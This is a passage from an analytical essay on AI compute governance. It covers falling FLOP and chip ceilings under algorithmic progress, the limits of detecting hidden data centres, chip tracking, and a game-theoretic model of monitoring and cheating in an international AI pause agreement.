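A schedule needs no new decision and continues through a political deadlock. A FLOP ceiling would have to fall by 24 percent each quarter to offset progress of 3× a year, and by 44 percent to offset 10×. But no one setting a schedule can anticipate a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. An advance of that size would leave a schedule built for 3× a year almost 22 months behind.

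Combining scheduled cuts with automatic triggers seems best for a quota meant to hold capability down. The scheduled cuts would cover ordinary progress, and a chip launch or test result could bring the next cut forward without a vote.

### Pairing a FLOP ceiling with a chip ceiling

A ceiling on training FLOP does not limit the number of training runs, and a ceiling on total computing speed still lets an owner train for years, so each covers part of what the other misses. The chip ceiling should be written in H100-equivalents or another measure of speed.

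Dividing the limit on total training FLOP by the limit on computing speed gives the minimum time a run needs to reach the FLOP limit. In the plan by Miotti and colleagues, as Koopmanschap and Barten summarize it, the limits are 10²⁷ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A cluster at the speed limit would need more than three years to reach the FLOP limit even at full utilization, so the speed limit is the tighter constraint on any shorter run.

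Scher and colleagues combine a limit on chips with a limit on training FLOP to make cheating slow. At the favourable settings described earlier, the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100-equivalents, needs 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They also limit memory to 1,280 gigabytes per cluster, partly to prevent owners from linking many small clusters into one illegal run. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building exceed the cluster limit.

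The FLOP ceiling and the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster both have to fall as algorithms improve. If regulators cut only the ceiling, by a factor of three each year, the time an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s needs to reach it falls from 730 days to 243 after one year and 81 after two. To keep the time at 730 days, regulators would also have to cut the permitted cluster size by a factor of three each year.

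A pair therefore doesn't make revisions less frequent, but it gives some protection when a revision is late. A firm that finds a better algorithm still has only the permitted hardware, so it can't immediately run dozens of experiments at the old FLOP ceiling.

### A low start or frequent revision

Al Ramiah et al. and Scher et al. agree that no fixed threshold will last, but propose different remedies. Al Ramiah et al. would regularly convene an expert panel to revise the limit and give regulators the power to act quickly. They base this on the EU's procedure for changing its own threshold. Scher et al. would start with a limit below today's frontier and restrict the research that would erode it.

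Setting the ceiling ten times lower gives an extra 25 months if progress is 3× a year, or 12 months if it is 10×, but the ceiling then erodes at the same rate as before. Restricting research changes that rate. If it reduced progress from 3× to 1.3× a year, the low case in the earlier discussion of a capped world, the time for a twofold erosion would grow from 7.6 months to 32.

The EU's objection period takes three to six months. Without such restrictions, an empowered regulator with that procedure could barely hold a FLOP ceiling within a twofold tolerance at 3× a year. At 10×, staying within that tolerance would require a revision every 3.6 months, so the regulator would have to accept a tolerance closer to tenfold or cut the ceiling before it had the evidence to justify the cut.

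Restricting research would also make the right threshold easier to find. MIRI thinks that predictions from scaling laws might become fairly reliable if data and algorithms stopped changing. The restrictions would burden researchers, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary in this case. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need so little computing that a compute threshold would miss them, however quickly a regulator revised it.

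The disagreement depends on how fast algorithms improve under a cap and how well a research ban works, and nobody has measured either. If progress under a cap is about 2× a year or slower, frequent revision is workable and the case for restricting research is weaker. If it is near 10× a year, revision alone looks inadequate. Revision and research restrictions can be combined, and Scher and colleagues' treaty also provides for emergency changes to its thresholds.

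### Where lowering has to stop

A ceiling that keeps falling eventually restricts ordinary computer users. A natural floor for the treaty's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is 10²² FLOP, which MIRI chose as its monitoring threshold to spare hobbyists. A run that size costs about $10,000, and a single H100 could finish it in four months. The last column below shows when the largest unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to one if its size fell at the same rate as the ceiling.

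| Algorithmic progress per year | Years for the ceiling to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Years for the cluster limit to fall from 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 17.6 | 10.6 |
| 1.6× | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| 2× | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The cluster limit would become impractical first. At 3× a year, anyone who owned a single leading chip would need monitoring after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be undesirable even if they could.

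Inspectors' ability to find hidden sites may disappear even sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well existing methods detect data centres of different sizes. The last column adds how quickly each site could exceed a 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization.

| Site in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Outward signs | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size | 28 hours |
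| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | fits in a 12-metre container | 117 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for classifying satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one. Electricity records help little with small sites, because a 100-kilowatt load looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses. They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on one open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But owners who deliberately hide their sites could conceal even larger ones.

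A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore already far too low to enforce by searching for hidden sites, so enforcement depends on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because very few companies can make them. If that tracking works, inspectors have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that of about 20 million leading chips produced so far, roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

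*The Closing Window* treats this problem as one of several ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It considers what would make a regime like Scher and colleagues' impossible later. Chips might spread too widely to track. Training limits might stop working because algorithms improve or because developers learn to train across many small sites. Someone might create a dangerous model before the limits apply, or political support might disappear.

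The paper also rates how easily governments could reverse each development. A state that refuses inspections can later accept them, and governments can repair a monitoring system that somebody has learned to evade. Algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because published methods remain available. If a cap arrives two years late and algorithms improve 3× a year, the limit has to be nine times lower to hold AI to the same capability.

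Nobody can tell in advance at what point restraint will become impossible, so the paper recommends inexpensive preparations now. Governments would register existing chips, encourage small users to rent computing instead of buying it, keep chip manufacturing concentrated and develop ways to verify what chips are doing. These steps would make a low ceiling easier to enforce without committing anyone to adopt one. The argument is qualitative, with no dates or probabilities, so it supports early preparation better than it supports any particular limit.

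### Less time to respond to a violation

An agreement can weaken as the parties' hardware grows, even if its limit stays correct. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop improving their AI systems for three years. Both keep adding hardware, which doubles every six months. One country leads by six months, and the other might secretly resume work.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the stationary leader. This is twice its initial lag because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and copying yields less as the gap closes. After a year of full compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The time falls because a secret programme would begin with much more hardware, while the gap in capability would be the same.

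The leader has to discover the violation and respond within this window. Each country pays for monitoring, which would reveal a secret programme at some average rate per month. Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to cooperation, 3.2 to cheating successfully and 1.0 to an open race. Cheating does not pay if:

monitoring rate ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ÷ window = 0.383 ÷ window

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At Gan's assumed cost of 27 per unit of monitoring, that limits the rate to 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 discoveries a month. The two conditions meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.9 months long. After that, deterring a violation costs more than the agreement is worth to either side.

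| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Responding takes one month after discovery | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Hardware doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | cooperation never starts |
| Follower has as much hardware as the leader | cooperation never starts |

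The date of 18.9 months is only an illustration. Gan chose the values of cooperation and cheating without evidence and assumed that monitoring never raises a false alarm. The example also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the same model the leader would still reach the final level of capability first. It fixes the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, cooperation can end after 12.4 months. When Gan replaced the example's mild risks with the catastrophe risks of the scenario behind the model, cooperation was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The example also assumes modest monitoring, which at the start would catch a cheater in time in only 32 percent of cases.

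The direction of the result is more reliable than the date. A detection standard that is good enough in the first year can be too slow in the second. For example, if a secret programme starts at month 12, discovering it after ten months is too late, though the same delay would have been acceptable for a programme that started at the beginning. Parties would have to revise their inspection standards along with the quota.

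Gan's assumption that hardware doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, is also on the fast side. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The response window shrinks in this model only because hardware accumulates, so a cap on each country's total computing speed would keep it at 12 months. A cap on the number of physical chips would slow the shrinking. With speed per chip growing 1.6-fold a year, the follower's research capacity would rise about 1.26-fold a year under Gan's equations, instead of doubling. A cap on training FLOP alone would not limit hardware growth.
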